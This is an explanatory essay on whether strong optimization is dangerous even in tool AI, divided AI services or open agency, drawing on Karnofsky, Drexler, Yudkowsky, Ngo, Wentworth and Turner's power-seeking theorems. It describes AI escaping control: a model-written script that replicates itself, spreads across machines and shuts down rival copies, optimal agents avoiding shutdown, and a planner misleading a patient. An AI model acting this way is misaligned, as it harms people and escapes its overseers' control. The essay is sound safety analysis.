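# Is strong optimization dangerous whatever system carries it out? The argument against relying on tool AI and divided AI services

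## What are tool AI, AI services and optimization power?

Tool AI, AI services and open agency are proposals for getting the benefits of very capable AI without building an autonomous machine that pursues its own goals. A tool gives people information or plans and leaves them to act. AI services spread the abilities of a general intelligence over many systems, each with a limited job. An open agency organizes such systems somewhat like departments in a firm, with separate systems to draft plans, criticize them and carry them out, while people choose among the plans. The proposals respond to a long-running worry in AI safety research that a machine far more capable than people, with different goals, could work against them and be hard to stop. Whether dividing the work removes this danger depends on where the danger comes from, and much of the disagreement is about optimization power, a measure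 of how strongly a process selects among possibilities.

### One factory, 1,000 plans

Suppose a company wants to build a factory. A language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to write more of it, drafts 1,000 different plans. A second model scores each plan. A manager reviews the highest-scoring plans and picks one. A third system carries it out by ordering steel, booking contractors, filing permit applications and rescheduling the work when a delivery is late.

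The drafting and scoring together make up a *search*, a procedure that produces candidates and keeps those that do best on some test. Taking the top scorer out of n drafts is called *best-of-n*, and here n is 1,000. The company could also give the top draft back to the first model, ask for 1,000 variations, score those, and repeat this for as many rounds as it can afford. The term *propose-and-select loop* covers both the single round and the repeated version.

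The *objective* of a search is whatever it selects for. The company would like that to be a factory that makes good parts cheaply, doesn't poison the river, keeps its workers and is still worth owning in twenty years. No program can measure that from a text file. The second model can produce a number, such as projected profit over ten years, so the search uses that instead. This number is a *proxy score*, a measurable but imperfect stand-in for what people want. *Book Review*, a Slate Star Codex essay on AI services, gives the familiar example of clicks on the web, which are easier to count than real value to the people clicking. An *evaluator* is whatever judges the plans. The second model and the manager are both evaluators, though she may read eight plans while the model reads a thousand.

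An *agent* chooses actions for their expected effects and adjusts them as results come in. The third system fits that description fairly well. The drafting model fits it badly, since it only turns input text into output text and gets no feedback on how its plan turned out. In the talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2018) said that researchers have no sharp definition of an agent, and that he was inclined to call a system one if it is best thought of as directed toward goals, and if it plans and interacts with the world. We would need a stricter definition than this to decide whether the whole pipeline, including the manager, counts as an agent.

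The last term, *wrapper*, means the code, roles and permissions around a model that turn its outputs into actions or keep them as advice. In the factory, the wrapper includes the script that asks for 1,000 drafts, the rule that sends only the best few to the manager, and the login that lets the third system spend money. A company can alter all of this without changing the models. For example, it could remove the third system, leaving a planning aid, or remove the manager, so that the top-scoring plan goes straight to the builders.

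### Counting selection in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to count how much selecting a process does. The count needs a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes, and a measure over those outcomes, which in a finite case can be a plain tally. Let p be the share of all possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the process achieved. Then

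optimization power in bits = log₂(1/p).

Picking the best of 1,024 equally likely options amounts to 10 bits of selection, because only one option in 1,024 is that good (p = 1/1,024) and 1,024 = 2¹⁰. If the company takes the best of the factory's 1,000 drafts, that is 9.97 bits. Each further bit requires twice as many options, so picking the best of a million is about 20 bits and the best of a trillion about 40. Bits also give a rough measure of how much of the selecting each party does. If the second model cuts 1,000 plans down to a shortlist of eight, it supplies about 7 bits, and the manager's pick from the eight supplies at most 3.

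All these figures depend on how the drafts are ranked. Suppose half of the drafts serve the company's real wishes at least as well as the plan with the highest projected profit. Choosing that plan is then 10 bits of selection if the drafts are ranked by projected profit, but only 1 bit if they are ranked by what the company wants.

The number of bits also depends on the starting set. In Yudkowsky's example, someone shuffles the letters of a book at random, and a trillion shuffles would come nowhere near producing a play as good as Shakespeare's. Compared with random strings of letters, even the dullest of the 1,000 drafts is extremely improbable, and nearly all of the selection behind it happened while the first model was being trained to write. The 10 bits measure only the selection the company added after that.

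The basic definition of optimization power concerns outcomes, and a plan has no outcome until someone carries it out. Yudkowsky says the definition can be extended to plans if there is some way to estimate what they would lead to. One can then ask how improbably good a plan is among all possible plans. This is the sense that matters for the factory, since the search ends before construction begins.

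The measure doesn't account for how varied the options are. Picking the best of 1,024 floor layouts is 10 bits of optimization. Picking the best of 1,024 plans that include layouts, lobbying, lawsuits against rivals and forged safety records is also 10 bits, but it leaves more room for harm. The measure also leaves out side effects. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not land heads on its next flip. The AI can apply slightly less than 1 bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then encloses a star in machinery to power its checks that the coin is gone.

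The formula also leaves out effort, and one critic in the same discussion complained that it makes no reference to the number of trials. Another critic compared two tasks that each output 10 million binary digits. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may differ, so only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros. Success counts for 9,999,999 bits, though a few lines of code can achieve it. In the second, the digits must form a music file that sounds nice. Many more strings qualify, which lowers the bit count, but almost anyone would call this task harder. Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy because a person sees the pattern at once. It would be the harder task for a searcher that guesses at random and learns only whether each guess was right.

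He distinguished optimization power from intelligence, which he defined as efficient optimization across many domains, and conceded that nobody can calculate optimization power exactly for the vast majority of real problems. The measure therefore works best for comparing amounts of selection from one fixed set of options, as in the factory, and is a poor guide to which of two machines is more dangerous.

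### Karnofsky's tool AI

The best-known proposal to build tools instead of agents came from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) assessed the research charity with which Yudkowsky worked. According to his summary, the institute expected that a future AI would maximize a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome, and that people's future would depend on whether that function matched human wishes. Karnofsky thought the plan to write such a function and switch the machine on was close to hopeless. He put the probability of a disastrous result above 90%, even if 100 of the best-qualified people in the world had checked the design beforehand.

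Karnofsky's alternative was something like Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change a setting. Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs with two steps. In both, the first step is to calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool explains the calculation to a user, including the action, its probable effects along the way and which other actions also score well. Wherever programmers can separate the steps, they can have the program explain instead of act, and Karnofsky observed that practically all existing software allows this. The factory pipeline would also be a tool of this kind without its third system.

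Karnofsky's case for safety depends on the tool's design as well as on the person at the end of the process. Neither of the tool's steps is an instruction to maximize anything, so he saw no reason to expect its output to be deceptive. He granted that it could be wrong, since a tool may misinterpret a question and rank a bad option first. But users could inspect its reasoning and see what a given utility function would recommend before anyone plugged it into an agent. If the tool needed more data, it would display a suggestion to collect some. He distinguished this kind of tool, which has no goals of its own, from the "oracle" of earlier discussions, a machine that does have goals and that people keep in a box and question.

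How far this applies to much more advanced systems depends on whether their thinking also separates into scoring and acting. Karnofsky found it intuitive that it would, but wrote that he was not highly confident. Yudkowsky replied later the same year and was not persuaded.

### Drexler's AI services and open agency

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, starts from how people make and use AI and describes AI systems as providers of services. A service delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time, such as a demand forecast for the new factory by Friday. A collection of services that covered every task, including developing new services, would have the range that people expect from artificial general intelligence, though no single system in it would need that range. Drexler calls this *comprehensive AI services*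 (CAIS). It includes agents, such as self-driving cars, as useful products, but he argues that progress in AI does not depend on them. His standard example of a powerful non-agent is a translation program. It might need superhuman knowledge of chemistry, history and human motives to translate well, but it would still be a function that takes in one string of characters and returns another. The risks he lists include giving bad actors better means and making dangerous agents easier to build.

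Large language models came soon after the report. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his abstract model fitted the new situation quite well, even though the technology was far from anything he had anticipated.

In 2023 Drexler put such models at the centre of a more specific scheme, *open agency*. Generative models receive goals as prompts and produce diverse plans, most of which are discarded. Diverse, independent critics help people compare the rest. Task-oriented agents then carry out the chosen plan in increments, under schedules and budgets, while separate monitors report back so that people can revise it. Drexler says the scheme suits jobs such as building a factory, which takes many skills over a long time. He thinks a single agent may be enough for driving a car or playing a board game. The factory pipeline above is a simplified open agency, with one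 proposer and one scoring model where Drexler wants several of each. He warns that the scheme divides roles without limiting how capable the system in any role may be, so the model that drafts the factory plans could be superintelligent.

Drexler has kept to this design since. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he calls it an "agency architecture" and compares it to how institutions already run large projects, with planning teams, decision-makers, operating units and reviews. In *Import AI 441*, Jack Clark (2026) described the outlook as a move away from singular systems and towards an ecology.

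Optimization power and tool AI were discussed together before either of Drexler's schemes existed. Yudkowsky had written that an AI which only answers questions must still act as a powerful optimization process, because good answers are a narrow target among all possible ones. Karnofsky quotes this passage in his second objection to the Singularity Institute, also posted on LessWrong as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, and calls it vague because ordinary software seems to optimize perfectly well in tool mode. The dispute is over whether making a system a tool, or dividing it among proposers, evaluators and executors, removes most of the danger of advanced AI. The opposing view is that most of the danger remains, because it comes from the strong search for high-scoring plans, whoever carries them out.

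## What does the argument claim, and in which versions?

The argument developed between 2007 and 2022, mostly in blog posts and online conversations, and it has no single agreed list of premises. Its proponents sometimes locate the danger in the plans that a strong search returns, sometimes in the kind of machine that training produces on the way to such plans, and sometimes in how easily a planner can be turned into an agent. Evidence could refute one of these claims without refuting the others.

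### A device that picks futures

The earliest text has no AI in it. In 2007 Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, described an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If the user chooses heads and flips a coin, the only history that survives is one where the coin lands heads. The user can also state a preference by degrees, by giving each outcome x its own reset probability r(x). If P(x) is how likely the outcome was without the device, its probability with the device is proportional to

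P(x) × (1 − r(x)).

A fair coin lands tails 99 times in 100 if the reset probability is 99% for heads and 1% for tails. For a machine that dispenses money, Yudkowsky suggests reset probabilities of 99.999999% for $10 and 99.99999% for $100, which make $100 ten times more likely relative to $10 than it would be without resets.

In the story, the user's elderly mother is inside a burning building, and he can't go in because he is in a wheelchair. He shows the device her photograph and sets it to favour futures in which she is farther from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The device has an Emergency Regret Button, but it resets nearly every future in which the user presses it, which leaves the futures in which he never gets the chance. In the one that happens, a burning beam crushes him as he reaches for the button. Ruling out explosions doesn't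 help much, because she then falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that a wish is safe only if it includes everything the user would care about in the result, which amounts to an entire human morality.

The regret button, a human veto, is the part of the story closest to tool AI. It fails because the device selects among futures that include the user's own behaviour.

How badly the wish goes depends on how strongly the device selects for distance. Suppose that without the device, a firefighter has a 1 in 100 chance of carrying the mother out, and the gas main has a 1 in a million chance of exploding. Under the formula, the explosion becomes more likely than the rescue only if its chance of avoiding a reset is more than 10,000 times the rescue's. With a weaker preference for distance, the firefighter would probably have carried her out.

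In the story, strong selection causes harm even though only the user has beliefs or wishes. The story can't show whether reading a plan first would have saved anyone, because the device brings about futures directly and never prints a plan. Yudkowsky added a note in 2024 saying that the post is about how much information it takes to specify human values, not whether a very capable AI would understand them.

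### Karnofsky's program, line by line

Five years later Yudkowsky answered Karnofsky's proposal for tool AI. In an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, Karnofsky had sketched a program for a far more capable Google Maps. With plainer names and one or two lines merged, it looks like this:

```
score = build_score(request)
for each action in possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
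    if score(outcome) > best_score:
        best_score = score(outcome)
        best_action = action
report(best_action)
```

The first line turns the user's request into a utility function. The loop takes each possible action, predicts its outcome from a fixed body of data and scores that outcome. If the score is the highest so far, the program stores it with the action. After going through all the actions, the program shows the user the highest-scoring one, broken into parts, with predictions for each. Karnofsky assumed that the program would understand requests about as well as a person does, and would predict as a person does but on much better hardware.

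Changing the word "report" in the last line to "execute" makes the program an agent without changing the search. *Tools versus agents*, a post from 2012, uses an example to show why that last line seemed so important. An AI that has to prevent human suffering comes up with two plans, one to kill everyone and one to cure all diseases and make people young and immortal. A person who sees both plans on a screen will choose the cures.

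Yudkowsky's objections start with the loop's search over actions. No computer can go through all possible actions, and even the real Google Maps doesn't check every route. A working version needs a cleverer way to find good actions, and the actions it finds will depend on that method as well as on the score. His example was Rubik's Cube. It took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. A machine that improved on this result would have to do original computer science and write its own code. Carrying out the short loop would therefore take a very capable problem-solver, and Yudkowsky expected planning tools and agents to be much more alike internally than they appear from the outside.

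The report line has its own problems. A full explanation of why Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, recommends a move would be a tree of billions of move sequences. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence because the resulting protein will cure cancer, people can't check that the protein will fold as predicted. A natural fix is to make the program prefer plans that its users can understand, but then it also selects for the wording of the answer and its effect on the reader.

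Yudkowsky borrowed a case from a commenter to show what can go wrong when a program is scored on the accuracy of its predictions. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that there isn't one, that he will die soon, and that the report is 99.999% reliable. It has predicted that he will kill himself when he reads this, which would end the disease at no cost and make the forecast accurate. Scoring the program on how good the result is creates a different problem. It may then tell the patient something false because believing it would lead him to the result the program rates highest.

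The program above scores the outcomes of actions and prints the winner, but it doesn't score the printout's effect on the reader, so this case doesn't fit it as it stands. The patient is in danger only if the program compares possible answers by their effects on him. A designer can avoid this particular failure by keeping the choice of plan separate from the choice of wording, but people may not be able to follow the resulting reports. Yudkowsky did not claim that any single failure was certain, and he wrote that he had not got far in working out precisely what a person's approval of a suggestion adds to safety.

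Yudkowsky and Karnofsky also disagreed about where the industry would go. Karnofsky expected AI to develop as tools because most software makes suggestions. Yudkowsky replied that most software acts without asking. Cars adjust their own fuel mix and trading programs place orders within microseconds, because the delay from asking a human usually outweighs the benefit of the advice.

### Hard problems as searches

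In September 2021 Yudkowsky debated these questions with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, on a chat server. Ngo thought it plausible that people could build AI that understands the world much better than humans do while being much less of an agent. In the transcript that Ngo and Yudkowsky published that November, Yudkowsky replied that the problems he had in mind share a form. One looks for an input x that makes

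score(result(x))

as high as possible, where the result function gives what x leads to and the score rates it. The x could be a DNA sequence, a plan written in English or the signals that a cat's brain sends to its muscles when it goes after a mouse. Karnofsky's loop has the same form, with actions as inputs and a prediction in place of the result.

Ngo suggested that solving intellectual problems is less dangerous than achieving outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky answered that every output of an AI has effects in the world, whatever its programmers call the task. If a superintelligent machine designs nanomachines, he saw no obvious difference in safety between sending the DNA sequences straight to a laboratory and having a person retype them into an email. He also reused his time machine example from 2007, now as a faulty device whose outputs happen to lead to more paperclips. If killing the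 programmers would result in more paperclips, he argued, that is a fact about the world that any strong enough search for paperclips can find.

The argument applies only to hard tasks. Yudkowsky pointed out that he could write a program that prints a one-sentence plan telling Ngo to save the world, and that it would be perfectly safe because he would not have had to work anything out to write it. The danger arises when a plan is useful because people could not have thought of it, since the machine must then have understood and worked through a great deal that its users haven't.

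Ngo next proposed a planner that receives a description of a hypothetical situation and returns a plan for it. Yudkowsky granted that such a system makes sense and might be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. But he argued that someone could give it the real world as its hypothetical, without changing anything inside it, and it would then be the planner he was worried about. Nate Soares, who moderated, objected on behalf of future readers that this planner still only describes plans, while an agent carries them out. Yudkowsky agreed that the difference was real but replied that the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from being the dangerous thing. (A shell is a program that runs a user's typed commands.)

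The conversation also covers what training produces. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers little by little to improve its results. Yudkowsky gave the example of a system trained to drive red cars, which could also drive blue ones without having seen any, because the two tasks have so much in common. He thought that very hard intellectual work and taking control of the world overlap in a similar way. A difficult problem breaks into many smaller ones, and training is likely to produce a few general methods that work on all of them before it produces a separate solution for each. He also compared training to evolution, in which natural selection rewarded human ancestors for things like chipping stone axes and outwitting each other, and the same brains later built nuclear power plants.

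He allowed that a system might prove theorems by combining a very large stock of memorized patterns with a deep search, without ever acquiring the general methods. In principle, someone could also build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, though he didn't expect training to find that system first. Ngo doubted that the abilities are so closely linked.

Yudkowsky asked readers not to report any of these replies as his main idea. He chooses his arguments according to what the other person doubts, so he would have given someone else different ones.

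### A list of plans that nobody has chosen from

Raymond Arnold found the debate confusing and discussed it with John Wentworth, an alignment researcher. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022) is his paraphrased and partly fictional account of their conversation. In Arnold's first guess, a careful researcher trains an AI that seems honest and easy to interpret, but to do anything hard, the system develops internal optimizers with aims of their own. A trained model that runs its own search in this way is usually called a mesa-optimizer.

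Wentworth replies that this is close but leaves something out. He asks Arnold to imagine a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. He claims that most of the plans that might work involve gaining resources in ways that are hostile to human values, though he supports this with only a rough argument about numbers. He then points out that he has described only a list, with no agent that chooses a plan or acts on one, and that the hard part is finding a good plan on it. In his view, the problem lies in the difficulty of the search itself, and people mistakenly locate it in the AI that makes the decisions.

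Arnold doubts the obvious reply, that a researcher could read the plans and throw out the hostile ones. The researcher may not be able to tell which plans are hostile, and may have to read a great many before finding a good one. Training the system to offer only plans that look reasonable could make matters worse, because it might learn to produce plans with well-hidden faults.

Arnold is impressed that the same difficulty has turned up both in an agent with optimizers inside it and in an oracle that only prints plans. The dialogue contains no calculation or worked example of a cancer plan, so its claim about the list is largely unsupported. Ngo commented that the same reasoning would imply that a chess program is dangerous, and that the argument needs a threshold for how hard a task must be before it applies.

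### The paperclip script

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) is a story, with commentary, in which a system that contains no agent produces one. The system is a language model with no aims and no memory between calls. Each call does the equivalent of about ten seconds of human thought. The model was trained to predict more or less random texts well, so training didn't push it to learn to gather resources or plan across calls.

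The user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests two online shops. When the user asks for a better way, the model prints a shell script, a short list of commands for the computer to run. The script would prompt the model for ways to get paperclips. For each idea, it would make a separate call to the model for code to carry it out, then run whatever code the model returned.

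In the story, the user reads the script and decides not to run it. The author then considers what might have happened if the user had run it. The script might have crashed. With somewhat better code, it might have sent thousands of emails or placed a dozen orders on Amazon. In the worst case, the output of one call identifies poor coordination among the calls and proposes a remedy, such as telling later calls how much time is left. To do that, the code has to recreate the program that launched it, and the new copy can modify itself. Copies use a command left in the terminal's history to spread across the local computers. One branch starts storing its results in a database, determines that it is better organized than the others and shuts them down.

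According to the author, no part of this system wanted any of this. Training had made the model good at answering questions, and a program that runs many copies of a capable model is a good answer to a question about how to get lots of paperclips. The author accepts that the finished swarm of scripts could count as an agent, and adds in the comments that agency is mainly a way to use power and much less a source of it. The title compares being extremely good at general tasks to a tiger, and agents to its teeth.

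The story also differs from the Outcome Pump, which searches through futures while the user waits. The language model did its searching during training, when it couldn't hurt anyone, and became good enough to reach dangerous answers without searching for them. Forbidding one kind of dangerous answer doesn't rule out the others. When the user forbids the model to call itself, it suggests calling another model. When the user wants only advice on running a paperclip factory, the advice leads to self-replicating nanotechnology.

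Everything that happens after the script appears is invented, and the escalation depends on a model writing very robust code under conditions it has never seen. In another comment, Ngo called the piece more of a story than an argument.

### Nine premises, three versions

An argument assembled from these texts has nine premises, of which two belong to every version.

1. Some of the work that people want from advanced AI, such as curing cancer, is so hard that a system can do it only through a strong search, either while it runs or during its training.
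2. The score that guides the search leaves out some of what people care about.

The plan version adds three more.

3. For hard tasks, many of the highest-scoring plans would do great harm if anyone followed them, because taking resources and preventing interference help with almost any goal. This is instrumental convergence.
4. What a plan leads to depends on the plan and on the world. It doesn't depend on whether the system that found it wanted the result, and handing the plan to a person to carry out changes little.
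5. The people who review the plans can't reliably pick out the harmful ones.

If all five premises hold, a strong search for plans is dangerous even when the system only prints the plans. The searcher version keeps the two shared premises and adds claims about training.

6. Training that selects strongly for success at hard tasks tends to produce general methods of getting results.
7. Those methods also work for results that nobody asked for, such as misleading the people who read the plans.

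In that case the danger is already in the proposer before anyone connects it to an evaluator or an executor. The assembly version is about what happens to a planner after it exists.

8. A system that can find plans that work needs only a small addition, such as a loop and a login, to start carrying them out.
9. Someone will make that addition because an agent is quicker or cheaper than an adviser, or else the system's own answers will include it.

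Most of the texts support more than one version:

| Text | Plan version | Searcher version | Assembly version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2007 | A wish goes wrong with no mind behind it | | |
| Yudkowsky's 2012 reply to Karnofsky | An answer can harm its reader | A good planner must be able to do original research | Most software acts without asking |
| Ngo and Yudkowsky | Every output has effects in the world | Learning to drive red cars brings blue ones with it | The planner is one command away from an agent |
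| *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* | Hostile plans fill a list that no agent has chosen from | Hard tasks produce optimizers inside the system | |
| *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* | Very good answers can be dangerous ones | | The model's answer is a script that builds an agent |

Yudkowsky would not put the fourth premise this way. Late in 2021 Rohin Shah, who summarized AI safety research for the Alignment Newsletter, sent him a draft account of the debate with Ngo. In it, Shah wrote that a plan could be dangerous even if no agent had specifically wanted the goal behind it. In their published exchange, Yudkowsky replied that the idea of no agent wanting the goal seemed confused to him, and that he would never restate his own opinion in those terms. If someone got stuck on the word "agent", he would try to do without it. He did hold that leaving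 people to carry out the plans is no significant improvement if the plans are powerful enough to save the world. The claim that plans can be dangerous even if nothing wants anything is therefore easier to attribute to Wentworth, as Arnold paraphrases him, and to the paperclip story.

Shah was more hopeful about unexecuted plans, for a reason that bears on the fifth premise. Such a plan can cause extinction only if it is too complicated for the people following it to notice where it leads. Shah thought this raised the level of intelligence at which an AI becomes deadly, perhaps by enough to matter. The plan version is therefore only as strong as its estimate of how well reviewers can spot a harmful plan. It doesn't depend on what goes on inside the system, because a crude program that checked billions of options could return the same harmful plan as a brilliant one.

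The searcher version would fail if systems became superb at bounded jobs without getting better at acting in the world. That would not refute the plan version, since a narrow system can still produce a harmful design. Conversely, if reviewers caught every bad plan that reached them, the plan version would fail, but the searcher version could still hold because the system might have learned how to influence reviewers.

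The best-known slogan for the assembly version is the title of the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, where "want" is a figure of speech. *Tools want to become agents* uses the word in the same way and gives a short argument that links the assembly version to the plan version. If someone asks a tool for the best plan within their means, that plan will use those means as effectively as possible. The means include the AI itself, which is smart and could be made smarter, so a good enough plan will give it a larger role.

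The assembly version is more compatible with Karnofsky's position than the other two are. If a planner is one step from being an agent, a company gains some safety by reliably refusing to take that step. Whether companies will refuse depends on costs, competition and rules as much as on the system itself. In the plan version, the same refusal adds little safety, because people would carry out the harmful plan themselves.

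## Why would a high-scoring plan be dangerous if nothing wants anything?

The plan version of the argument depends most on the premise that instrumental convergence holds for plans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave the standard statement of instrumental convergence, made the claim about agents with goals. John Wentworth extends it to a bare list of plans and supports the extension with a counting argument.

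### Counting the plans that work

In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Wentworth expects most plans that would cure cancer to be hostile to human values. He reasons that a process that gets results by whatever means are effective takes few bits to specify, but human values take a great many, so a plan is unlikely to respect all of them by accident. He thinks it is a mistake to picture an oracle that prints 100 plans, about half of them reasonable.

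A toy case turns those bits into a share. Suppose a factory plan is harmless only if it gets ten yes-or-no matters right, such as whether the river stays clean and whether the workers learn about the risks. Suppose also that the plans that work split evenly on each matter, independently of the others. Then 1 working plan in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 is harmless. If 2²⁰ plans work (1,048,576 of them), 1,024 are harmless and 1,047,552 are harmful. Someone who draws a working plan at random, with the same chance for each, gets a harmful one with probability

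1,047,552 / 1,048,576 ≈ 99.9%.

With 33 such matters, only one plan in 8.6 billion would be harmless. This calculation doesn't depend on any system wanting anything, which was Wentworth's point.

The conclusion depends heavily on assuming that the splits are even and independent, though. A plan to rent a building in an existing industrial park leaves most things people care about as they were, so it gets many of the ten matters right together. "Harmful" is also very broad here, since a plan that gets nine matters right and one wrong might only annoy the neighbours.

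### What the proposer is likely to draft

Nobody draws plans uniformly. In the factory example a language model writes the drafts, and it learned to write from text in which people mostly hire contractors and apply for permits. Suppose it is w times as likely to propose any particular harmless plan as any particular harmful one. The chance that a working draft is harmless is then

w / (w + 1,023).

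| Preference for harmless plans (w) | Chance that a working draft is harmless |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 1,023 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% |

So the same list of plans gives the opposite result. Small differences can produce a millionfold preference because a language model builds a text piece by piece, and the probabilities multiply. If two plans are each 500 words long, and each word of the ordinary plan is 3% more probable than its counterpart in the hostile one, the ordinary plan is about 2.6 million times as probable. This doesn't show that real models have such a preference, but it does mean that we can't judge the danger from the number of harmful plans without knowing how likely the proposer is to write each of them. Mathematicians call such a weighting a measure, and Wentworth's conclusion depends on which measure is the right one.

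A commenter on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* made a similar point about file compression. No program can shorten every book in a library of all possible texts. Compression works in practice because the texts people want to store are a tiny, very unusual part of that library.

Humans are some evidence that plans can be unusual in the same way. A commenter on Wentworth's dialogue asked why people, who are far better at finding plans than any other animal and have complicated values, aren't constantly ruining one another with single-minded schemes. The commenter suggested that people's aims change along the way, partly in response to other people. Someone who sets out to get a new job may want something rather different by the time an offer comes.

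But the reversal in the toy case assumes that some ordinary plans work. For a problem no one has solved, perhaps none do, and a proposer that keeps to ordinary plans will then mostly produce failures. Picking the highest-scoring draft can also undo the preference for ordinary plans. In the last row of the table, about one working draft in a thousand is harmful. If the harmful plans always scored higher because they command more resources, the best of 1,000 working drafts would be harmful 64% of the time, and the best of 10,000 almost always.

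In the discussion of Wentworth's dialogue, one commenter doubted that the rarity of good plans matters much. If 1% of plans are good, finding one takes about 7 bits of selection, and if only 0.00000001% are good it takes about 33. The commenter saw no clear qualitative difference between the two, because developers can train a model to imitate people's judgments of plans and then use it to steer the search. A critic answered that if each judgment takes ten hours of thought, people would need about 100,000 years to come across a single plan they approved of. (The critic was assuming one good plan in 100 million. At 33 bits it is one in 10 billion, and the wait is about 11 million years.)

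The reply was that people can compare two bad plans and say which is less bad, without waiting for one that succeeds. Researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip in much the same way, by comparing its failed attempts.

The critic's better objection was about why good plans are rare. A few more bits of selection won't get a Go program that loses 99.999% of its games against an expert program to win half of them, because its losses have a common cause. If a proposer seeks resources because that is how it solves problems, the occasional harmless plan may be luck, and approving it won't produce a reliable source of harmless plans. The first commenter agreed that 33 bits was far too optimistic and guessed between 1,000 and 100,000, though neither of them had data on plans. He or she still expected the obstacles to be cost and engineering, not anything fundamental.

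### Counting goals

The best-known mathematical work on instrumental convergence involves keeping the planner fixed and counting goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite number of states by choosing actions. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more reward over time.

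They define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average across many different reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever can expect a reward of 1/2. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in will take the better one. The larger of two such random numbers averages 2/3, so having the choice raises the agent's expected reward by 1/6, whatever the states are.

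The main results in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) concern what "most" reward functions favour, with "most" used in an unusual sense. The paper illustrates this sense with a version of the video game Pac-Man that has only three endings. Pac-Man can die at once by running into a ghost, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the rewards 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. Death gets the 10 in two of them, and a fruit gets it in the other four, which makes survival the best choice in those four.

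The general definition works the same way. One takes any reward function, shuffles its numbers among the states in every possible way, and counts how many of the shuffled versions favour each option. If at least as many favour option B as favour option A for every starting reward function, then B counts as optimal for most. The definition does not measure how often anyone would choose a reward function that favours B.

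Turner and colleagues prove that keeping options open comes out ahead in this count if the futures it leaves available include a copy of those available otherwise, with the states relabelled. They assume that the agent always knows its current state and follows an optimal policy. They also show that, in many environments where an agent cannot leave the shutdown state, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown if the agent maximizes its average reward over unlimited time.

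The paper only conjectures that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others. It acknowledges that there is no formal understanding yet of when seeking power, in its sense, takes power away from anyone else. By its definition, an agent with more options has more power even if everyone else has as many options as before. This is a serious gap for the plan version of the argument, which depends on plans harming people or overriding them.

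The choice of measure matters here too. In a footnote, the authors note that their count treats all shuffled versions of a reward function equally, although some are more likely than others to come up in practice. AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but the authors add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't reward bad kinds of power-seeking.

Wentworth's argument also differs from this mathematics. He fixes the goal, curing cancer, and counts the plans that would achieve it, while Turner and colleagues count the goals for which an optimal agent would do a certain thing. A company that asks for a factory has one goal. If most reshuffled versions of that goal would favour keeping options open, the company learns something about its own case only to the extent that its goal resembles one picked at random from those versions. Its goal might resemble one if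 the score contains unnoticed errors, but the theorems don't establish that.

### Procedures that maximize nothing

An obvious objection is that no real system behaves optimally. Turner and Tadepalli drop that assumption and replace it with a property they call retargetability. A decision procedure has some adjustable setting, which could be a reward function or just a number. It is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if one can always shuffle a setting that leads to A into one that leads to B. Suppose that every setting leading to A has n such shuffled versions, and that these never coincide with the versions of any other setting. Then, among all the shuffled versions of any given setting,

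settings that favour B ≥ n × settings that favour A.

The proof matches each setting that favours A with n settings that favour B, never using the same one twice, so at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

The procedure can be very crude. One of their examples takes a number from 1 to 6, sends Pac-Man to the ghost if the number is 1, and otherwise lets him live. It has no reward function and doesn't compare outcomes, yet Pac-Man survives for five of the six numbers. A procedure that always sends Pac-Man to the ghost isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

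This is the closest the mathematics comes to showing that a plan can be dangerous even if nothing wants anything. But "seeking power" here means little more than ending up in the larger set of outcomes. Concluding that the plans are harmful requires the further assumption that the larger set is the harmful one.

Turner and Tadepalli also look at Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must leave the first room to see most of the game. Far more final screens are possible outside that room than inside it, so a procedure that can reach any of them and picks by reward will leave the room under most reward functions. DQN, an early learning algorithm, never left the room, and changing the reward could not make it leave. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores well enough for the reward to make a difference. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms, including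 planners, are generally easier to retarget. If so, the tendency would grow stronger as systems improve.

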